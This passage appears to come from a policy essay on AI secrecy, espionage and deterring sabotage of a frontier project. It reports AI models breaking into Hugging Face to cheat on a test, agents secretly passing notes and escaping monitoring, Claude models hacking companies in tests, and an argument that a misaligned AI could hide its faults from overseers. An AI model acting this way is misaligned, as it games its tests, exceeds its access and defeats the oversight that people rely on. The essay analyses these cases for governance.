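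A developer cannot count on that kind of inattention. DeepSeek benefited from it because few people expected a small Chinese company to matter, and it ended once the company became famous. The case is better evidence that outsiders misjudge a developer's hardware. They had assumed that American export controls kept Chinese companies further behind than they were, and even after the release they disagreed about how many chips DeepSeek owned.

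### One voluntary disclosure

In November 2026 OpenAI published a measurement that developers normally keep secret. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the pretraining loss of the company's models since 2022. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is a measure of how badly it predicts. For a text of *N* tokens,

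loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. The quantity is also called log-perplexity. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted companies to use it to agree on common limits, and accepted that publishing it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

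overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Two days later METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had fitted a line to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) used 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

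A rival could use these figures to estimate when OpenAI will reach the next threshold. The figure would have to fall by another 0.06 to 0.08, from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68. That would take about five to six months at 0.156 a year, compared with about three years at the old rate. METR's range widens the estimate to between three and eleven months, and the trend since February may not continue. Even so, the rival would have a rough idea of how much time it has left to act, which partial uncertainty is supposed to hide.

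Outsiders drew other conclusions from the chart. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as the first real evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed that pretraining had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and concluded that most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from later stages of training. The chart also includes an internal model clearly ahead of anything OpenAI sells.

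gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that information already public explains most of the jump. OpenAI's president had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and many people in the field knew that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining before then. A rival that had collected such remarks would already have had a plausible account of the jump, and the disclosure added a measurement of it.

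The blogger and others warn that the loss depends on how a model divides text into tokens, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. More importantly, the loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and error. In Kaplan's comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below both o1 and o3. Kaplan concludes that the loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A rival reading OpenAI's chart can therefore infer a minimum for the company's progress, but not how far the company has gone beyond it.

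### Results that reveal an unreleased model

Unreleased models also become known when their results are published. *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), gives two examples from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory, found with an unreleased version of Claude.

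A proof is the strongest evidence of a hidden model's ability because anyone can check it. But both companies chose to publish theirs. A developer that wanted to hide its progress could have withheld the proofs, though it would have given up the prestige and whatever use other scientists might have made of them. These cases show how readily companies display their strongest results, but they are little evidence of how well a government could suppress such results.

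Accidents are harder to hide. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal test. The company said one of the models was more powerful than any it had released (Fortune, 2026). Any rival that read the disclosure learned that this model existed and was good at hacking. If a secret project's models can escape from their tests, they may expose the project without any help from a spy.

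### Employees and journalists

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that staff were arguing over whether to release them or even to keep training new ones. Two days later Huxiu retold the story in Chinese.

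More than two dozen people talked to one journalist, which is a lot for any organisation that depends on secrecy. Many talked because they were afraid of what their employers were building. If that fear grows as models improve, employees will be most inclined to talk when the developer most wants silence. However, they mostly revealed that the models existed and roughly how large the lead was. Knowing that a model is "far more powerful" would help a rival decide whether to worry, but not when to strike or what to hit.

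Research methods can also leak through conversation. Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, says that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks, and that researchers talked about their work at parties. It warns that a Chinese company could offer someone who knew everything $100 million to join it. Aschenbrenner was arguing for a much larger national effort, so he had reason to make the situation look bad, and some of this may have improved. But people still move between the United States and China. In December 2025, the Chinese company Tencent made a former OpenAI researcher its chief AI scientist. Even without taking any documents, someone who makes such a move can know which approaches worked and which were a waste of time.

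The essays also suggest that methods can be protected, because perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know exactly how a breakthrough works, and a company could vet and monitor them closely. Trading firms such as Jane Street manage something similar. People in the industry told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation could give away enough to wipe out a firm's advantage, yet these firms have kept theirs. The comparison is imperfect, because traders have little reason to publicise their methods, whereas AI researchers build their careers on being known for theirs.

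Until about 2022, the leading laboratories published most of their important advances, and reading their papers was the easiest way for outsiders to learn about them. The laboratories have since largely stopped publishing these advances, which is the clearest sign that companies can reduce leakage when they have a reason to.

### Break-ins

A rival can also take what it wants, and the security firm Hacktron showed how little this may require. According to the firm's own report, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), it combined two critical vulnerabilities on 25 July 2026 and took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Jungco's *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours* (2026) reports that the researchers, with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, exploited a flaw in a forum and then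 a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets one login open many services, and reached internal systems in under 72 hours. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) adds that they got into the company's internal code repository before reporting the flaws.

An AI company's code contains much of what a rival would want to know about its methods. Hacktron told OpenAI what it had found, and the public learned of it about eight weeks later. A foreign intelligence service would have said nothing and tried to keep its access. The reports describe access to code and employee accounts but do not mention model weights (the large file of numbers that makes up a finished model), which a company may protect much better.

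Theft by an insider can go unnoticed for longer. In March 2024 American authorities arrested a Google engineer who had begun copying files about the company's AI computing systems in 2022, while secretly working with Chinese companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Aschenbrenner's essays say there are probably many more such cases. This is a guess, but undetected thefts would not appear in the public record.

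### The five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND define each of the five security levels mentioned earlier by the strongest attacker that a laboratory at that level could probably keep from stealing its weights.

| Level | Strongest attacker it is meant to stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled professionals looking for easy targets |
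| SL3 | Criminal gangs and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to withstand an attack by about a thousand people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024, RAND judged that no laboratory could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably need help from national security agencies.

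*Situational Awareness*, which draws on RAND's work, lists what this would involve. All data centres, including those that only run finished models, would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would need security clearances, work under constant monitoring in rooms built for classified material, and know only their own part of the work. Running any code would require approval from several people. The developer would vet every hardware supplier, and an agency such as America's National Security Agency would keep trying to break in to test the defences. All this would slow research considerably. One security expert told Aschenbrenner that China could probably still steal a private company's model weights if this were its first priority, even if the company did everything it could to protect them.

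The leading laboratories' security started far short of that. According to the same essays, Google DeepMind admitted in 2024 that it was at level 0 of its own scale, on which stopping the most capable states would take level 4. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated states.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field most needs. The respondents' top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Their top ten also includes secure hardware modules for storing weights, and encryption that protects models while they run. The paper discloses that some of the people behind it work for companies that would profit from its advice. But if the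 field still needs to develop such hardware and encryption, probably no laboratory has reached SL5. Hacktron's success also suggests that parts of OpenAI's network were open to attackers far less capable than a state.

Reaching SL5 would not by itself hide a developer's progress. RAND designed the levels to protect model weights. A rival can plan sabotage without the weights, but it needs to know roughly how far the developer has got, and one employee can tell it that in a sentence. The press could also report on a laboratory's latest model even if the weights were secure. High security does more to hide weak points, since a rival that cannot get into the network cannot easily map it.

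### Secrecy in the United States and in China

AI capabilities and research methods are hard to keep secret in the United States. Its leading developers are companies that compete for customers, staff and investors by showing what they can do. Anthropic's shares now trade on the stock market, so it has to publish accounts. California law makes it very hard for employers to stop staff from joining competitors, and journalists can publish what employees tell them.

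China's government has more ways to enforce silence. Its 2017 intelligence law obliges companies and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work and keep it secret, and the Communist Party has its own organisations inside large companies. An article like the one in Axios, with two dozen insiders at two leading companies, would probably not appear in the Chinese press. The government has also tried to stop people from taking knowledge abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information, a technology news site, reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports.

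Chinese companies, however, release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download, run and study. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face, an American company, investigated the break-in using GLM 5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. A foreign government can test such a model for as long as it likes, without the owner's knowledge and with any safeguards removed. It can learn far more this way than from a product it can only use over the internet.

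Open weights still leave out the training data and the failed experiments, and a company that publishes one model may be keeping a better one private. A Chinese project could keep releasing ordinary models as cover. If the leading companies suddenly stopped releasing models, that would itself suggest something had changed.

China can probably hide an unreleased model for longer than the United States can, provided it starts hiding the model before many people know about it. The evidence for this is lopsided, because American courts and newspapers expose Chinese spying while nothing comparable exposes American spying in China. Outsiders therefore cannot say how much Washington already knows. The American government could also adopt some of China's methods by taking over a project and classifying it, but the staff, partners and former employees of the companies involved would already know a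 great deal.

### Weeks, months and years

A company may be able to keep the existence of a much stronger model secret for only weeks once hundreds of employees are using it, because employees talk, the model does something conspicuous, or the company decides to show it off. A small group under government control might keep the secret for some months. How long a project can hide its existence also depends on the physical traces described earlier, which researchers cannot remove by keeping quiet.

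The general idea behind a breakthrough seems to stay secret for months. Reasoning models are the best example. In November 2023 journalists reported that OpenAI had a promising new method called Q*. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and hid the model's full reasoning from users so that competitors could not copy it. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1-preview, and published R1, with an account of how it worked, four months after o1-preview. OpenAI's head of research said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas. Good security does not prevent independent discovery, because a competent competitor who knows that something is possible already has a large part of the secret.

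Exact figures and details can stay hidden for years. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 but did not publish its loss on this measure until November 2026. Recipes for preparing data and the many small improvements that make training efficient may stay hidden as long if only a few dozen people know each one and nobody breaks into the code. But these estimates are based on publicly known exposures, and a foreign intelligence service may have learned some of the secrets much earlier.

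How close the developer is to a recursion matters most for sabotage, and it is probably one of the secrets that last for months. Outsiders cannot observe it directly, and their estimates shift with each announcement. The developer may not know precisely either, which makes the answer harder to steal. Months of secrecy may be enough to hide a recursion that produces a decisive advantage within a few months, but if it takes years, the rival will probably find out in time to act.

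## What near-complete secrecy would cost

Even if a developer managed to hide an intelligence recursion for the few months it needed, the secrecy would still have downsides for the developer and for people who had no say in it. No frontier AI project is publicly known to have been run in near-complete secrecy, so the evidence comes from companies that keep some things secret and from older secret research in other fields.

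### Customers and investors

A model that nobody outside the project knows about earns nothing from customers, and frontier AI has become very expensive. Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2026 puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at a rate of about $40 billion a year. The $40 billion that OpenAI raised from investors in March 2025 would pay for about one year of spending at that rate.

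Probably only a government could fund a secret AI project of this size for long, so taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Private investors have financed projects this large before, such as the Channel Tunnel (about $21 billion in today's money) and the Gorgon gas project in Australia (about $54 billion), but they knew what they were paying for. A secret AI project would have to raise similar sums without telling most investors what the money was for, and a company with publicly traded shares, like Anthropic, could hardly keep such spending out of its accounts.

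A company that hides only its best model gives up much less, because it can go on selling older ones. It loses the extra money that customers would have paid for the new model. In return it has more computing power for its own research, and competitors cannot study the model or train on its answers. Keeping the model internal makes commercial sense when

value of faster research + value of keeping competitors behind > extra income from releasing the model

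Until recently, the income from releasing a model was usually worth more to a company than keeping the model secret, because AI did little research and a famous product helped the company recruit staff and raise money. That could change once a model can do most of a researcher's job. Running thousands of copies on the company's own problems might then be worth more than using the same chips to answer customers' questions, and recruiting people would matter less. The company could still earn some income from the hidden model by giving limited access to a few clients, such as trading firms, that pay a great deal for good analysis.

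If cheap models already do most of what customers want, a company loses little by withholding a better one. But if a competitor releases a model clearly better than the older ones, the company has to respond or lose customers. If its models improve by learning from real use, it may also need customers for training. So far, though, the staff debates Axios reported have been mainly about safety, not commercial advantage.

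### Slower research

Secrecy rules limit who can work on a project and what they can tell each other. Nobody seems to have measured how much the precautions needed for SL5 would slow AI research.

The effect on hiring is the easiest to quantify. The United States normally gives security clearances only to citizens, and in 2024 a top-secret clearance took about eight months on average. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that in 2022 about 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Some of the researchers from China have become American citizens, but a project that excluded the rest would lose a large part of the field, and some of those excluded might go to work for the rival. Limits on publishing would also put off researchers who want to be known for their work.

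How much delay a developer can afford depends on its lead. Suppose it would need *T* months to finish if it worked openly, and the rival would finish *L* months after that. If secrecy slows the developer by a fraction *s*, it needs *T*/(1 − *s*) months, and its lead disappears when

*s* = *L*/(*T* + *L*)

A developer with 24 months of work left and a six-month lead over a rival would lose the whole lead if secrecy cut its speed by 20%. It could slow down more and still stay ahead if secrecy also slowed the rival by leaving it fewer ideas to copy.

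AI may reduce this burden. Copies of a model need no clearance and cannot move to a competitor, and their owner can record everything they write and erase their memory. A few trusted researchers might direct thousands of them. However, AI agents may be hard to supervise. Gioino reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months before they broke into Hugging Face.

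### The weapon of openness

*The Weapon of Openness* (1989), an essay by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, makes the classic argument that secrecy weakens the country that practises it. Kantrowitz defines openness as public access to the information needed for public decisions. He accepts that openness also helps adversaries, but argues that an open society gains more than it gives away.

Secrecy keeps outsiders from correcting a project's mistakes. Kantrowitz distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to protect. In open science, critics attack cherished errors at meetings and in journals. Critics inside a secret project cannot call on outside experts, so the side with more political influence tends to win. Secrecy also hides waste and corruption, and Kantrowitz expects both to get worse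 the longer the secrecy lasts.

One of the essay's few concrete examples is an objection to open research on cryptography from Bobby Inman, a former director of America's National Security Agency (NSA). Inman feared that a handful of academics would show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz took this to mean that the NSA expected those countries' secret programmes to miss things that open researchers would find, and that the NSA's own secret programme might be missing things too.

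The history of cryptography supports both sides. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997. By 1977 American academics had independently found and published the same ideas, which open research then turned into a basis of secure communication on the internet. On the other hand, the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, years before academics published it. Secret organisations such as the NSA have also lasted for decades without obviously getting worse at their work, although outsiders can't easily judge.

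For AI, the cost of secrecy depends heavily on whether the damage grows with time. Kantrowitz conceded that secrecy can work for a while in an emergency, because people bring the habits of an open society with them. He thought the United States would have done worse in the Second World War if it had entered the war with a long-established system of secrecy. A secret AI project that recruited from today's companies and finished within two years might avoid most of the decay he described, but it would still lack outside critics from the first day.

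### Fewer people to find faults

Outside critics matter most if the technology is dangerous. The fullest argument for this is the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project. Kokotajlo guesses companies typically have a new capability for three to nine months before they announce it. He expects them to wait longer once AI can automate their research, because their leaders will fear a public outcry, faster competitors and government intervention.

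Kokotajlo thinks these leaders would still tell the White House. A president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, whereas one already involved would see the whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the world's most capable AI was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

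The technical part of the argument concerns AI systems that end up with aims their makers did not intend. Developers can fix many such failures once they notice them. In the worst cases, the AI acts to stop them noticing, and a single case could be catastrophic if the AI is more capable than the people checking it. Kokotajlo expects at least a few such failures in a hurried project run largely by AI. He therefore thinks the most likely result of a secret project is a misaligned superhuman AI that its owners believe is safe. Even if the AI did what its owners wanted, they would have unprecedented power, and few outsiders would know enough to object.

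Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he believed it would start an intense race, which someone careless or power-hungry would win. He now thinks rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China's government will find out what is happening whether or not the American public does. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He also came to think that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse so much power.

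Kokotajlo proposes that developers keep the weights away from terrorists, but tell the public what their best internal systems can do and publish their case for believing that those systems are safe. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to any model still in use inside the company. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for faults. He concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and says he is not confident in the argument.

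Events in 2026 support his concern about missed faults. Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI told reporters, according to Gioino, that companies often run their most powerful models internally with important safeguards switched off. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, and its monitoring failed to flag the attack. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests that ran without the monitoring used on public versions.

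These incidents happened at companies that publish a lot, so secrecy did not cause them. But Hugging Face was free to disclose the attack and investigate it. If a classified project had been responsible, the government would have had a reason to hide its role, and other developers would have learned less. Releasing finished models to outside testers is not enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

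The best defence of secrecy is that a rival's spies may learn much less than Kokotajlo assumes. China would probably find out that a large project existed, but its progress would be harder to discover, and publishing regular scores for the best internal models would help China measure it. A rival could also try to recruit some of the ten thousand researchers. A supporter of secrecy can accept outside checks but insist that they happen in private, as legislators and scientists with clearances already do for weapons programmes. Private checks would help to find faults, though with far fewer people than Kokotajlo wants. They would do less to limit the power of those in charge if the same government decided who got a clearance.

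Older arguments for secrecy are mostly about publishing designs. An essay on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, warns that if careful researchers publish their work, the most careless person in the world can use it first. This is a good reason to protect weights and code, as Kokotajlo also wants, but not to hide that a model exists or what it can do. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom likewise distinguishes openness about capabilities from openness about code. He expects more openness to have mostly good short-term effects, but finds the longer-term effects too complex for a simple verdict.

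### Outside evaluators

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to give a few outsiders access while limiting what those outsiders could publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

Six employees of METR, the evaluator that analysed OpenAI's loss figures, now work in Anthropic's offices. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), their access is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to leave out sensitive information in categories it defined in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

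OpenAI's terms are stricter. It signed agreements with four organisations in November:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, as it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
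- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that it will have access to at least one internal-only model but cannot publish results about such models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
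- Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the company's own researchers.

Critics told NPR that the agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, and only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Gyges (2026) criticizes Anthropic's arrangement with METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small and too close to the company socially, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

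When METR published its first results from Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic still let METR publish its main conclusions about risk.

The public learned some important things this way. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the factor just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought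 they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These redactions protect Anthropic's methods from competitors, but they do little against sabotage, because METR still published an estimate of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. A developer worried about sabotage would have to keep such conclusions private too, and the public would then have to trust whoever received them to act on them.

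### What the law requires

A private company in the United States cannot legally keep a large frontier project completely secret. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Illinois also has a disclosure law, SB 315. The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

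| Law | What the public gets | What the government gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Company details, assessments of the risks from internal use, and serious incidents within 72 hours |
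| EU AI Act | A summary of the training data | Notice of models above 10^25 operations, technical documentation and serious incidents |

California law requires a company's framework to explain how it governs the internal use of its models and protects unreleased weights, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Another firm, ZwillGen, explains that a company can remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must give its reasons and keep the full version for five years, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law.

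Much of the most sensitive information is already confidential. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, companies submit their assessments of internal use privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain these assessments or incident reports through the state's public records law. New York has a similar exemption, and from 2028 its regulator will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

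Confidential reporting therefore removes most of the conflict between these laws and partial uncertainty. Near-complete secrecy would still be illegal, because the company has to publish a framework. Confidential reporting also creates more places where information can leak. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California officials can share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. A foreign intelligence service might find one of these offices easier to break into than the company.

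The laws also leave gaps. A separate company that trained only models below 10^26 operations, like most of the year's Claude models, could stay near the frontier without coming under either state law. The penalties are also small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, less than Anthropic spends on computing in fifteen minutes. A company that ignored the law would probably lose more from damage to its reputation and from employees reporting it under the law's whistleblower protections.

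A project run by the federal government would avoid most of these obligations, because states generally cannot regulate federal work. Its contractors' position would be less certain unless Congress overrode the state laws. The EU's act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a model that never left a secret American project would probably fall outside it anyway. But a government project would avoid the legal conflict by not disclosing its work, and the public would then depend on Congress to oversee work that it might not know about.

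### What partial secrecy avoids

Near-complete secrecy would impose all of these costs, but partial uncertainty would avoid some. They are ranked from easiest to hardest to avoid.

| Cost | Who bears most of it | Does partial uncertainty avoid it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial | Taxpayers or investors | Almost entirely |
| Legal | The developer, and the public that loses information | Mostly |
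| Research | The developer | Partly |
| Safety and accountability | Everyone else | Only a little |

A developer that does not hide its existence can keep its customers and publish the documents the law requires. It still has to protect its methods and weak points, but it can apply the strictest rules to the few dozen people who know the most important secrets and let others work more freely.

The harm to safety is the hardest to avoid because it comes from hiding progress, which a state must do even to keep rivals partly uncertain. Outsiders need information about that progress to judge whether safety work is keeping up, but a rival could use the same information to time an attack. Private evaluators can reduce this harm, provided they can report what they find to someone with the power to stop the project.

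## How much uncertainty makes sabotage too risky

Under partial uncertainty, the rival has to decide whether to attack without knowing the project's progress, its weak points or the likely response. That may deter it, but some of these doubts could also make it more inclined to attack.

### Who argues that doubt is enough

Nobody seems to have written a full defence of partial uncertainty. The most direct statement is a short passage in Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* about what the United States could do if it rejected MAIM. Alongside hardening its projects and threatening retaliation, it could deliberately make it hard for China to tell how far American AI has come, where and how to strike, and how the United States might respond. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than a MAIM stand-off in which the two sides have not agreed on red lines.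 They do not say how much uncertainty would be needed to deter sabotage.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr of RAND finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about another country's AI would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He also suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI infrastructure, as part of a strategy that includes mutual promises not to attack. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that an opponent facing an explicit red line knows how close it can safely come, whereas a vaguer threat might have kept it further away. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume that states would be unsure how large any lead was and how long it would last, and so would be less inclined to do anything drastic.

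Together, these writers suggest that a rival risks a great deal by attacking, so it needs to be fairly confident that the attack will work and that it can live with the consequences. On this view, the developer can undermine that confidence without hiding the whole project. It only has to hide enough to make success look too unlikely, or punishment too likely, for the attack to be worth the risk.

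### A rule for the rival's decision

How much is enough depends on what the rival stands to gain and lose. Sabotage pays when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *r* × *R* + *c*

where

- *p* is the chance that the project, if left alone, would give the developer a decisive strategic advantage
- *s* is the chance that sabotage would stop it
- *L* is what the rival would lose if the developer gained that advantage
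- *r* is the chance that the developer would retaliate
- *R* is what retaliation would cost the rival
- *c* is the direct cost of the attack.

The left side is the expected gain from sabotage and the right side is the expected loss. The attack threshold is where the two are equal. All six numbers are the rival's estimates, which may be wrong.

Since sabotage often only delays a project, "stop" has to include any delay long enough for the rival to catch up. A six-month delay would be enough if the developer were four months ahead, but not if it were two years ahead.

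Suppose a rival is considering missile strikes. It sets *L*, its loss if the developer gains a decisive advantage, at 100 and measures the other costs on the same scale. It estimates *p* at 0.6, *s* at 0.7, *r* at 0.5, *R* at 60 and *c* at 2. The expected gain is 0.6 × 0.7 × 100 = 42, and the expected cost is 0.5 × 60 + 2 = 32, so attacking is worthwhile. To deter the attack, doubt would have to make the expected cost exceed the expected gain. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these quantities. The table below keeps *L*, *R* and *c* the same.

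| What the rival believes | *p* | *s* | *r* | Gain | Cost | Does attack pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting estimates | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 42 | 32 | Yes |
| It may miss the weak points | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 24 | 32 | No |
| The developer may have a hidden way to retaliate | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 42 | 47 | No |
| The project is probably not a serious danger | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 21 | 32 | No |
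| The project is almost certainly a serious danger, but the weak points are unclear | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 36 | 32 | Yes |

With the starting estimates, the developer does not need to create much doubt. The attack stops being worthwhile once *s* falls below 0.53 or *r* rises above 0.67.

### Doubt about weak points

Hiding weak points lowers *s* because the rival may hit the wrong target. Suppose a missile strike on the right site has a 70% chance of stopping the project, but the rival thinks the key work is equally likely to be at any of seven sites and can strike only four. Its chance of success falls to 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.4, which is low enough to deter it in the example. A rival with more missiles could strike all seven and bring *s* back up to 0.7, but this much larger attack on the developer's territory would be more likely to bring heavy retaliation.

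The developer has to hide its weak points thoroughly, because the rival will choose whichever method of sabotage looks best. Mueller warns that an AI project can be attacked at many points, so a defence that leaves some of them exposed may be worth little. If the developer conceals which building matters but the rival knows that a single power line supplies the whole complex, *s* hardly changes.

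A developer can also lower *s* without hiding anything. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If that is right, spare capacity at many sites would protect a project even if the rival knew where they all were. This resilience is expensive and reduces efficiency, but it gives the rival less reason to suspect a secret bid for dominance.

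### Doubt about the response

A developer can raise *r* by letting the rival suspect that it has hidden ways to retaliate. The worse the possible retaliation, the lower the chance of it needed to deter sabotage. If *R* were 400 instead of 60, a chance of retaliation above 10% would deter the missile strikes in the example.

A completely secret capability deters nobody. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that opacity makes deterrence harder because each side struggles to judge the other's capabilities, intentions and credibility. States often make threats believable by showing what they can do, and secrecy limits this. Secrecy about retaliation therefore probably works best when the rival already knows that the developer has powerful forces and is unsure only how the developer would use them.

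Delaney gives an example in which this kind of ambiguity seems to work. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a member country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would respond. Delaney uses this to show that a rival could deter the developer with vague red lines, but a developer could also be vague about how it would respond to sabotage. In both cases, the opponent can see the other side's forces but doesn't know whether it would use them.

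### Doubt about progress

Doubt about progress is a less reliable deterrent, because it can move *p* in either direction. A rival that loses its information may become less sure that the developer is about to gain a decisive advantage, or it may start to worry if it was relaxed before. In the example, the rival does better by attacking when *p* is above 0.46, so secrecy that raises its estimate from 0.3 to 0.6 would lead it to attack when it otherwise would have held back.

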